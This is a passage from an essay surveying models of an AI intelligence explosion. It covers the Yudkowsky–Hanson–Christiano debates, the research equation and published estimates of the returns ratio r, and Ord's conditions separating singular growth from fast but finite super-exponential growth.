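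A model can permit singular growth without forecasting it. Ord, who has worked through the mathematics of the most explosive cases, said in an interview (Wiblin, 2026) that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

### Yudkowsky: returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He sorts the possible answers by how much further improvement each improvement leads to, a measure he adapts from the neutron multiplication factor in nuclear reactors.

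If the answer is well below one, the process dies out. He illustrates this with a system whose gains are the logarithm of the work it puts in. If it puts in 1,000 units of work, it gets back about 6.91. If it reinvests those, its return rises to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If the answer is slightly above one, as he thinks it has been for the world economy, growth is steady and compounding. If it is well above one and each round is quick, there is an explosion.

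The speed of each round matters because a self-improving system would choose the investments that raise its ability soonest. If it can repeat an investment that multiplies its ability by 1.001 in an hour, after a year it will be about 6,300 times as able. A single investment that takes the whole year and multiplies its ability by 100 would gain it far less. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to rewrite its code or rent existing computers long before it builds chip factories.

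His main evidence for high returns is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the improvement didn't require a hundredfold increase in size. Human brains also use about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little, natural selection would have shrunk brains to save energy each time a mutation made them more efficient. Instead they grew, which suggests that better brain designs made it more worthwhile to have a large brain.

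Natural selection improved the brain from outside. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if a mind faced the same difficulties but supplied the effort itself, and so applied more effort as it got smarter. He thinks that under natural selection, intelligence rose in proportion to accumulated selection pressure or somewhat faster. If it rose in proportion, recalcitrance was constant, and the intelligence of a mind that supplies its own effort would grow exponentially. If it rose as the square of accumulated pressure, the growth rate would be proportional to intelligence to the power 1.5 (p = 1.5), and the model would reach infinite intelligence in finite time. Yudkowsky doesn't say which of these relationships held. He predicts that a self-improving mind will either get stuck or break through into rapid growth, and that few minds will stay in between for long.

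The evidence has several weaknesses, most of which he discusses himself. Selection pressure on intelligence probably increased during human evolution, and if it took increasing pressure to produce steady gains, the returns were diminishing. People also exist only on planets where evolution produced intelligence, so they would find that it had succeeded on their own planet even if it very rarely did elsewhere.

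Another difficulty is that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from language. People can pass on what they learn, so knowledge builds up over generations, and a species can gain that ability only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only barely gained it. They can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, or make a thousand copies of their best scientist, and AI might do both.

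The fossil record also stops at human level, so it gives no direct evidence about what happens beyond it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued from a human example: Alan Turing's somewhat greater ability led to the computer, while an average person's led to nothing comparable. Thorstad similarly objects that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Yudkowsky's answer is that there is no known reason for intelligence to become much harder to improve just above the human level, and that people have obvious room for improvement, since most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

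Human evolution is good evidence against the claim that every small gain in intelligence needs an exponential increase in hardware. It is much weaker evidence about p for AI systems, because they differ from brains in design and people improve them by different methods.

### Hanson: many small innovations

Hanson doubts that one project could outgrow everyone else. According to Yudkowsky's summary of his position, which Yudkowsky notes Hanson hasn't confirmed, economic growth comes from a very large number of people who each contribute a little. On this view, no single participant accounts for more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and this stays true when some participants are AIs. The first human-level AI would join an economy of billions of people, so for some time the world's AI research would matter more than anything an AI did to itself.

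Suppose one project does 1% of all useful AI research and then doubles its productivity. The field now does 101 units of research instead of 100. If the project sells its improvements, or its rivals copy them, everyone speeds up by about 1% and the project gains no lasting lead. Hanson has also asked why earlier tools that help people make better tools didn't cause the same explosion. His example, according to *Superintelligence 6*, is computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's plan for computer tools that would rapidly improve themselves.

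The argument is weaker if one project already does a large share of the relevant research and keeps the results to itself. If that share is 50%, doubling the project's productivity raises total research output by half, and the project keeps most of the gain.

Hanson does expect a sudden jump in the growth rate, but he expects the whole economy to share in it. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, he describes past acceleration as lumpy, concentrated in the transitions from primates to humans, to farmers and to industry. He predicts that in the next era the world economy will take between a month and a year to double.

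Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating from those transitions. He argued that throughout history, people reinvested their gains in tools, farms and schools but could never enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so a mind that could do those things should achieve more than past growth suggests. He also complained that people got different answers by choosing different precedents, such as farming and industry for Hanson and Moore's law for the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Hanson said he had plenty of data about human minds but none about the returns to bigger or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky accepted that his own model gave only vague, qualitative predictions.

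### Christiano: a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds a very powerful AI system, somebody could build a slightly worse one. The worse version would already be valuable, so with enough money in the field, somebody would build it and put it to use. The powerful system would then be only a modest improvement on one already in use.

Christiano argues against a sudden jump from self-improvement (Yudkowsky and Christiano). If AI can improve itself, he expects it to overtake human researchers when it makes progress about as fast as they do. He sees no reason for it to start out doubling its capability every ten seconds when people take a year. He also argues that if one system could set off an intelligence explosion that took a day, then years earlier another system could have set off one that took a month, so the slower explosion would have happened first.

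This depends heavily on the slower system arriving years before the faster one. If the system that needs 30 days is ready only ten days before the system that needs one day, the faster system finishes first and the earlier one gives hardly any warning. Yudkowsky accepts that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, but he thinks the gap could be a month or even an hour.

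He also argues that a technology can improve smoothly while its effects jump. Chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was doing a tenth of its business. He adds that inventors often make breakthroughs outside the areas where most of the money is being spent. His example is AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. Other companies were spending billions on software at the time, but no other team of that size and computing power was working on quite the same problem.

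Christiano replies that AlphaGo improved quickly because a large laboratory had taken on a problem that individual programmers used to work on. Such jumps become rarer once an industry has spent heavily on a problem, because the leading projects have already found the easy improvements. On the comparison with chimpanzees, he argues that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build spacecraft, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems generally useful. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that a fairly small change in a mind's design can produce a huge range of abilities at once.

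Christiano does allow for one kind of sudden takeoff. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, and then change course after AI has become very capable. Intermediate systems would have existed by then, but nobody would have used them to speed up the research.

### What each position commits its holder to

These arguments are about different things, and some are compatible. A singular curve has no jumps before its asymptote, so Christiano could be right about continuity and Bostrom about singular growth. Christiano gives an example in which AI doubles the speed of all AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If that pattern continued, it would reach a singularity within a year of the first doubling.

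| Position | Shape of growth | Smooth or sudden | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, constant recalcitrance | Exponential | Smooth | Depends on constants he doesn't fix |
| Bostrom, falling recalcitrance | Singular | Smooth | 18 months in his example |
| Bostrom's overall conclusion | None specified | Either | Minutes to years |
| Thorstad | Doubts that exponential or singular growth would last | Not the issue | None given |
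| Yudkowsky | Accelerating, with no particular curve | Sudden, once returns pass a threshold | Seconds to years |
| Hanson | Exponential, at a much faster rate than today | Gradual for any one project | World economy doubles every month to every year |
| Christiano | None required | Smooth | Follows only with an estimate of the gap between successive systems |

### The 2021 exchange and the evidence since

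Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their conversation looking for something to bet on. One candidate was Codex, then a new OpenAI model that wrote computer code. Christiano thought it was still almost useless. He expected its revenue to climb quickly to below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if the technology had stagnated for five years, or if it had improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere had adopted it. He offered to bet against Christiano's smooth curve, but they didn't agree on terms.

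Near the end, Christiano identified what he called "the real disagreement". Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be the first of its kind in some important way. It might be the first to have a "core of generality", meaning a way of thinking that works across almost every subject, as human thinking does. Or it might be the first whose improvements to itself lead to even larger ones. Christiano rejected both ideas outright. But they could find few predictions that would distinguish their views in advance, because the dramatic effects Yudkowsky expects begin only after a system has crossed his threshold.

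Language models have improved in many steps since then, and they now contribute to AI research itself. At Anthropic, AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research and development. Christiano had said that AI would automate AI research gradually. Yudkowsky had said it wouldn't be surprising if a powerful prototype appeared before AI had taken over large parts of that research, either because earlier versions weren't useful enough or because big companies hadn't adopted them. On this point events have matched Christiano's prediction, since the earlier versions were useful and at least one leading company adopted them quickly.

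This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's threshold. He said in 2021 that his model didn't rule out AI becoming widely useful before anyone found the core of generality, and that he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal ten years later without it. Gradual progress so far is what he would expect if the threshold were still ahead, and it doesn't show that the rest of the transition will be slow. At Anthropic, AI took on about a quarter of that work within five months.

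Self-improvement can cross a threshold without any visible jump at first. Suppose the first improvement is worth 1 unit, and each later round yields 0.999 times as much as the round before. After 100 rounds the total gain is about 95. If each round yields 1.001 times as much instead, the total is about 105, and an observer would struggle to tell the two apart. After 10,000 rounds the first loop has levelled off at about 1,000, while the second has passed 20 million. Those 10,000 rounds would take 5,000 years at six months each, or about a week at one minute each.

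## Singular growth from automated research

Most recent models of an AI takeoff borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wanted to explain why economic growth had stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Applied to AI, the equation implies that whether growth becomes singular once AI does all the research depends on a single ratio, r. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold for singular growth.

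### The research equation

For AI software, the equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is again software quality, and E is research labour, the effective number of researchers at work.

The exponent λ measures the returns to adding researchers. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1.

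The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. With β = 1, every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

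A fixed staff therefore produces growth with p = 1 − β, which is slower than exponential whenever β is positive. To keep A growing exponentially, the staff has to grow too, so that E^λ rises as fast as A^β. This happens when A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of E. The ratio is the returns to research:

r = λ/β

If r is 2, for example, a field that doubles its workforce every two years can double its software quality every year.

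### Closing the loop

Now suppose AI does all the research. If better software halves the computing power that an automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation with the exponent that Ord gives, p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A grows, p is above 1, and growth is singular. Growth is exponential at r = 1 and slower than exponential below that.

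The two quantities are related by

p − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1)

So r determines whether growth is singular, but the strength of the acceleration also depends on β.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the workforce still only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months and progress slows. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, ideas still get harder to find, but the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency grows without limit as the eight-month mark approaches. Since λ is 1 in this example, r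 is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

### The population precedent

Economists had already found singular growth in models of human population. Ord describes a 1993 model by Michael Kremer in which larger populations produce more ideas, and better technology supports larger populations. Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2.

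Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the 1960 population model that Thorstad mentions to two thousand years of data. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model's curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, largely because people in richer societies have fewer children. Better technology stopped leading to faster population growth, and nothing in the two thousand years of data had indicated that it would. In the AI version, the assumption that corresponds to this link between technology and population growth is E = kA.

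### How fast the acceleration would be

Chan and colleagues' example with p of about 1.39 comes from this model. They set λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.

| Doubling | Length | Time since the start | A at the end | Growth rate at the end, compared with the start |
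|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.6 months | 8 | 2.2 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.1 months | 32 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16.1 months | 128 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17.3 months | 512 | 11.4 times |

Once progress is ten times as fast as today, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. With the same β and a fixed human staff, A would grow roughly linearly.

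The dates depend on what the initial 4.5 months refers to. The table and the asymptote at about 19 months are based on a first doubling that actually takes 4.5 months. But 4.5 months could also be the time a doubling would take if progress stayed at its initial pace. In that case, acceleration shortens the first doubling to 3.9 months, and Li and colleagues calculate that the asymptote comes at about 16.7 months.

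A larger uncertainty is how fast progress would be on the first day of full automation. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, although automation could greatly enlarge the workforce. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives a workforce of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands employed by leading AI companies. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

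Eth and Davidson guess that the larger workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and λ and β kept Chan and colleagues' values, all nine doublings would take less than four months. The size of the initial workforce changes k but not p.

The value λ = 1.40 is hard to take literally because it implies that a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Duplicated work should make the speedup smaller than the increase in staff. The data constrain the ratio r better than they constrain λ or β, so *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, starts from an estimate of r = 1.25 and assumes λ = 0.4, which gives β = 0.32. With λ = 0.4, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress only 16 times as fast.

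The table shows how much this choice matters. The first row uses Chan and colleagues' values, and the last uses those from *GATE*. In the middle rows, r stays at about 1.39 but λ is lower. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every row.

| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
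| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 91% | 44 months |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 95% | 75 months |

Growth is singular in all four cases, but a tenfold speedup in progress takes more than four times as long in the last row as in the first. An estimate of r alone therefore can't support a forecast of 17 months.

### Estimates of r

When software quality and research labour both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. Researchers can therefore estimate r from human research, before AI automates any of it, but the two growth rates are difficult to measure.

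The three estimates that Chan and colleagues averaged come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025). Ho and Whitfill measured software quality by how little computing power or data a system needs to reach a given level of performance, and used the record of published papers to approximate research labour. Their statistical method comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which applied it to computer vision and four other kinds of software. The method starts with a wide range of possible parameter values and gives more weight to those that fit the historical record.

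| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Ho and Whitfill | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
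| Solvers for logic problems | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | none given; standard error 0.15 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the intervals lie entirely above 1. One of these is for language models, the field closest to the systems that would automate AI research. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish, which has the best data, is below 1. Even for Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues found only weak evidence that extra research effort caused the improvement, because they couldn't rule out that progress had attracted the effort.

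Eth and Davidson combined several kinds of evidence and reached a higher range. They began with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. For algorithms in general, they compared a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives r of about 4, a figure they treated with great caution. They also argued that these measures miss some software progress, and settled on a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had steadily growing computing power for experiments.

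Progress can still be very rapid for a while when r is below 1. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but A still rises about thirtyfold in less than a year. With r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, so A reaches the same level in about two and a half months.

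### Whether research labour keeps pace with software

The claim that growth is singular when r is above 1 assumes that doubling A doubles research labour. If labour rises only as A^s, with s below 1, then p = 1 + sλ − β, and growth is singular only if s × r is above 1. That requires s above 0.72 with r = 1.39, and above 0.79 with the computer vision estimate of r = 1.26.

People still do much of the research, so the current loop is weaker than the one in the model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the current loop's strength without assuming full automation. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their calculation, AI progress would accelerate without more staff or chips if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported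 productivity gains among AI engineers suggest the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

On these rough numbers, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger and don't rule out its crossing the threshold soon. Their result is compatible with r above 1, because r describes how productive research labour is. The missing strength could come from AI doing more of that labour.

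### Efficiency and intelligence

The assumption E = kA is most convincing when A measures the efficiency of *running* AI. If each automated researcher needs half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. But existing estimates of r for AI mostly measure the efficiency of training it. Developers can use more efficient training to build a more capable system, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour rises in proportion to A in this case too, but call the assumption questionable.

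Ord's more basic objection is that, if A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, which he calls a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

Tadepalli doubts that having more researchers can make up for lower ability. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Singular growth requires high enough returns to both.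 If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, developers spread the same computing power over more tasks without gaining more automated labour.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability from the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to better software. Each doubling lets AI take over roughly 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting estimate is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

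The returns to efficiency are much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli combines one estimate of how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run with three estimates based on training, and concludes that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs across the range of published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The share depended mainly on how fast efficiency grew. It was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

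Chan and colleagues also consider the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, but conclude that this could make the true r higher than estimated. The two arguments are compatible. If ability matters more than numbers, the standard model underestimates the value of progress that makes AI cleverer and overestimates the value of progress that only makes it cheaper. The net effect on the loop depends on how much of each kind of progress AI research produces.

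### Biases in the estimates

Rising computing power probably makes r look higher than it would be on a fixed stock of chips. If software efficiency triples each year while staff grows 2.4-fold, r is about 1.25 when staff is the only input counted. Cunningham and colleagues argue that research effort should also include the computing power researchers use, with each input weighted by its share of spending. If staff accounts for a third of spending and computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, total research effort grows about threefold, which lowers r to about 1.0. On a fixed stock of chips, only the labour part of that effort could grow, which might weaken the loop further.

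Some software advances also work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most computing power to find and test. As computing power grew, researchers could find the easy improvements at each new scale, but with a fixed stock of chips they would run out of new scales to explore. Chan and colleagues, and Eth and Davidson, note that better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would partly offset this limit.

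Other gaps in the data make r look too low. Most estimates count improvements in the main phase of training but leave out later refinements, such as further training for particular tasks or software that lets a model use tools. Eth and Davidson think including these gains might as much as double r. They suggest that counting abilities earlier systems lacked could plausibly double it again.

Errors in counting researchers could bias r either way. Work on language models draws on ideas from computer vision, so a count of language researchers alone misses some of the labour. If the number of researchers in neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the number in the counted field, the count overstates the growth of total labour, and the estimate of r is too low. Faster growth in the neighbouring fields would make the estimate too high.

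The largest disagreement is over how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.5 and the highest about 2.6. Most of the biases above are smaller than this difference.

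Even a precise estimate of r would apply only to the period it came from. There is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, so r must eventually fall below 1, which would end singular growth. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this to happen just above human level. They add that the sooner AI can take over all AI research, the less of the available improvement people will have already made, and the more likely r is to be above 1 when it does.

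## Super-exponential growth without a singularity

Under the power-law equation dA/dt = kA^p, super-exponential growth always ends in a singularity. In August 2026 Ord argued that this result is specific to that equation. Under other equations, such growth can continue forever and remain finite at every date. He thinks AI is more likely to grow this way, because each cycle of a real feedback loop takes time.

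### How long the climb to infinity takes

The power law is one case of a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f is any rule that turns the current level of A into a speed. At that speed, a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb from the starting level A₀ gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, A passes every level before the date t*. Otherwise, A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows. Ord calls a finite integral the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, since otherwise A would stop rising. Mathematicians already knew this test as Osgood's criterion. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses it to distinguish AI progress that diverges at a finite date from progress that is merely very fast.

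With f(A) = A² and A starting at 1, the integral is 1, so the singularity comes after one unit of time. With f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the integral is infinite.

Ord's main example lies between these two:

dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 2 and its first doubling takes a year, it squares every year, reaching 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. This is double exponential growth, in which the exponent grows exponentially. The first four doublings take 12, 7, 5 and 3.9 months, and the hundredth takes about five days.

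The doubling time of A shrinks toward zero, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But successive doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite, whereas the doubling times under the power law with p above 1 have a finite sum.

No value of p in the power law gives super-exponential growth without a singularity. Growth is super-exponential only if the growth rate f(A)/A rises without limit as A rises. For A log A, that rate is log A. For the power law with k set to 1, it is A^(p−1), and even A^0.01 eventually outgrows log A. A log A therefore eventually grows faster than the power law with p = 1 but slower than with any p greater than 1. Anyone who assumes a power law before estimating p from data has already ruled out this kind of growth.

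The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same gap much earlier. His paper *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) modelled computers doing the research that makes computers faster. Knowledge grows exponentially if computing power rises in proportion to the world's knowledge, but it reaches a singularity if computing power rises as the square of knowledge, for example because computers become both faster and more numerous. This surprised Moravec, who had expected no singularity in that range.

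Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) used algebra software to look for the exact threshold. He confirmed that any power above 1 gives a singularity, though it may be far away. In his units, a power of 2 puts it at time 1 and a power of 1.01 puts it at time 100. He then tried x(1 + log x), which gave a double exponential and no singularity. Squaring the logarithmic factor brought the singularity back. Multiplying x(1 + log x) by a factor built from the logarithm of the logarithm gave a triple exponential without a singularity, and another layer gave a quadruple exponential.

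Moravec's threshold is therefore a sequence of rules that each grow slightly faster than the last:

A log A, A log A log log A, A log A log log A log log log A, ...

None of these gives a singularity. Raising the last factor in any of them to a power even slightly above 1 produces one.

Kurzweil preferred double exponential growth, and claimed in *the law of accelerating returns* that the history of technology already shows it. His explanation, as summarised by Sandberg (2009) in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, was that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, so the growth rate itself grows. According to Ord, Kurzweil said in a 2003 discussion with Moravec that A log A was more plausible than higher powers of A because it has no vertical asymptote, and he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite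 knowledge.

That is a weak reason for choosing between the two curves. Double exponential growth also passes every finite limit, only later, so a finite world would have to stop it too. In the example that starts at 2 and squares every year, A exceeds 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after about eight years.

Ord offers his own mechanism for A log A. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then double each one's productivity. He concedes that this works only under narrow conditions. If ideas also got slightly harder to find with each doubling of A, growth would eventually fall below exponential. He would treat the possibility as little more than a footnote, except that the equation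 also assumes instantaneous feedback.

### Loops that take time

In a differential equation, every tiny gain starts contributing to the next one immediately. But AI systems improve in steps, since developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in very short steps. A smooth curve describes the sound well enough, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

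Suppose A starts at 1, and each pass through the loop takes six months and adds A² to A. The last column gives the average doubling time over each pass.

| Trips completed | Time | A | Doubling time during that trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 year | 6 | 3.8 months |
| 3 | 1.5 years | 42 | 2.1 months |
| 4 | 2 years | 1,806 | 1.1 months |
| 5 | 2.5 years | 3.3 million | 17 days |
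| 6 | 3 years | 11 trillion | 8 days |

This growth is explosive by any ordinary standard, but it has no singularity, because only finitely many trips around the loop fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if each trip adds A¹⁰⁰ or 2^A. It also holds if trips get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, since that minimum still limits how many trips fit.

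In the continuous version of the same rule, A grows at a rate of A² per six months and reaches infinity after six months, when the loop in the table has only reached 2. The continuous version grows faster because early gains speed up research within the first six months and so produce further gains, while in the stepwise version they don't speed up research until the first trip around the loop ends.

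The table also shows why Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time. The doubling time falls from six months to eight days and would continue towards zero, while the generation time stays the same. Growth is super-exponential if the doubling time falls to zero, but it reaches a singularity only if the generation time does too.

### The singularity theorem

Ord's theorem states exactly how fast the generation time has to fall. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth trip and ΔAₙ the amount by which that trip raises A. There is a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

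- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... have a finite sum;
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... add up without bound.

Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the condition on gains "boundlessness".

If the generation times have no finite sum, the loop runs only finitely many times before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise above its starting level plus that total, even after infinitely many runs. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite total, the loop runs infinitely many times before a fixed date, and A passes every finite level before then.

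Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A.

If both loops start at A = 1, each completes its fourth trip after a little over two years. By then the multiplying loop has passed 10⁶⁰⁰, while the adding loop has reached about 3.1. Yet only the adding loop has a singularity, because its generation times sum to about 100.6 years. The multiplying loop's generation times sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. The adding loop takes about 63 years to reach 100, and it overtakes the multiplying loop only in an extremely short interval before its singularity.

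Growth can reach a singularity even if the gain from each trip around the feedback loop stays constant or shrinks, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. Ord concludes that a singularity depends almost entirely on shortening the time each trip takes.

### Solomonoff's chips and Moravec's threshold

Solomonoff's example of AI that takes over the research behind its own chips meets both conditions. In Ord's simplified version, the generation times of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on sum to four years. Computing speed doubles with each generation, so it grows without bound within those four years.

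Solomonoff's original essay, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), uses a pair of differential equations and doesn't contain that series. In these equations, money buys AI researchers at the current price of computing, and the price falls at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, human and artificial. Computing costs were then halving about every four years. He expected them to halve in two years once AI had doubled the research community.

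Solomonoff started his equations at the point where $100 million would buy machines equal to 10,000 computer scientists, which he took to be the size of the whole field. If society then spent $10 million a year on such machines, the equations would reach infinity about 11 years later. At $100 million a year this would take under five years, and at $1 million a year more than 21. He warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and he forecast only that the research community would be at least 100 times as large by the end of those 11 years.

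Suppose the time needed to design each generation of chips is inversely proportional to the speed of the chips used to design it, and the first generation takes two years. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the first thousand generations take 15 years and the first million take 29, and the total grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, infinitely many generations take only about 3.3 years in total. According to Ord, Moravec found that the dividing line between a finite and an unlimited total is again n log n log log n and so on.

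Growth can therefore be singular even if speed doesn't double each generation. It is enough for speed to rise as n², where n is the generation number, although the 101st generation is then only 2% faster than the hundredth. But the argument does require the design process to keep getting faster as chips do, so factories, materials and tests would all have to speed up too.

### A fixed delay before deployment

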